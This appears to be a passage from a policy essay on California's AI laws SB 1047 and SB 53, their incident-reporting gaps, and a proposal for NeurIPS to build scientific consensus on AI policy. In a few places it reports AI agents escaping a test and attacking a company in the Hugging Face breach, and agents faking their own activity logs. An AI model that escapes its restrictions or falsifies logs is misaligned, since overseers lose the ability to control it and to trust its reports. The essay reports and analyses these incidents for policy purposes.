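California's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 is a partial test of what happens when lawmakers wait for more evidence. Eight members of Congress had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". After the Hugging Face breach, Scott Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong", and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years. The breach showed that models could escape a test and attack a company, but it killed nobody, so it did not confirm the warning about mass casualties.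 Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach.

Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna's reason was that the federal government should regulate AI, and no incident would refute that. Under an if-then agreement in 2024, both sides would have had to say what evidence would change their minds, which might have revealed that they disagreed about more than evidence.

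### What SB 53 produced in its first year

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was an attempt to avoid the dilemma with evidence-generating policy, meaning rules such as disclosure and incident reporting requirements that are intended to inform later decisions. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for such measures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

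The published safety frameworks gave outsiders a standard to check companies against. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a proven violation could cost millions of dollars under SB 53, whereas breaking a voluntary promise would have been mainly an embarrassment without the law. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law, but the accusation came from a private group. That fits the advocacy group ARI's prediction, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

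Whistleblowers may supply less evidence than supporters of California's AI law hoped, because late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

Incident reporting did not capture the year's most important case, the Hugging Face breach. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the California Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local reported that the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed also fell outside the law.

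SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the first two conditions, but that the higher risk would be the hardest to show.

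The fourth category is also circular, because the law makes deception a condition for the report that would start an investigation, yet an investigator may need weeks to establish that a model was deceptive. METR and Redwood published their findings, which included agents faking parts of their own activity logs, in late August, after Snow had spoken. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but this incident involved models escaping their developer's restrictions, which is close to the danger the legislature had in mind.

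Outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state has received, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first annual summary is not due until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A report has to include little more than a date and a short description, so officials would still have many questions even with full compliance.

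California has since relied on its older powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for more details about the security of its models. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can obtain far more information than an SB 53 report, but only after harm has occurred.

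Legislators did learn what to fix from the law's failure to cover the breach. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations. He also told them to speed up two new laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

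The recommendations, published two months later, call for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms to justify the recommendations. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included audits and a shutdown requirement. Alondra Nelson, one of the four outside experts who advised on the new report, had also co-written the *Science* article.

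Evidence moved California from disclosure towards binding rules, at least on paper, but little of the evidence the public can see came from SB 53. The best-known incidents became public because Hugging Face caught an intruder and developers chose to disclose what they found. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising or dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, including behaviour by unreleased models. They would also let regulators update the list of reportable events and investigate further.

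### A body to state the consensus

Better reporting would give lawmakers more evidence, but they would still need someone to tell them what most experts make of it. The International AI Safety Report summarises research and notes where experts already agree, but it doesn't try to build further agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes giving the task of building consensus to the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

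His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote. Where they cannot agree, they record dissent and use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

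Bommasani suggests starting with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. The subjects could be narrow. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". A statement from scientists about which tests qualify would help both regulators and companies.

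Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy, and that judging whether a test is sound is a scientific task. Others think AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

Industry influence is a harder problem. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, employ many of its attendees and are represented in its leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a paper has only a few reviewers, and an organiser can replace any who have a conflict. A statement on which tests regulators should require would affect companies that employ a large share of the field, and excluding their employees would leave a much less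 representative group.

Consensus can also hide the risks that matter most. Critics of the IPCC argue that its reports favour expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and play down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. In the cost example, a panel that reported only the average estimate of 3% would hide a 50% chance that the true figure was 1%, at which the rule loses money. Lawmakers would learn more from the spread of views and the reasons for it.

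An AI panel would also have to work much faster than the IPCC, which has produced six main reports in 37 years. The United Nations has created its own scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC. Bommasani wrote in 2025 that the panel's function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might have jeopardized its role. The surveys would be the easiest part of his proposal to try, because a conference does not need governments' permission to survey its members.
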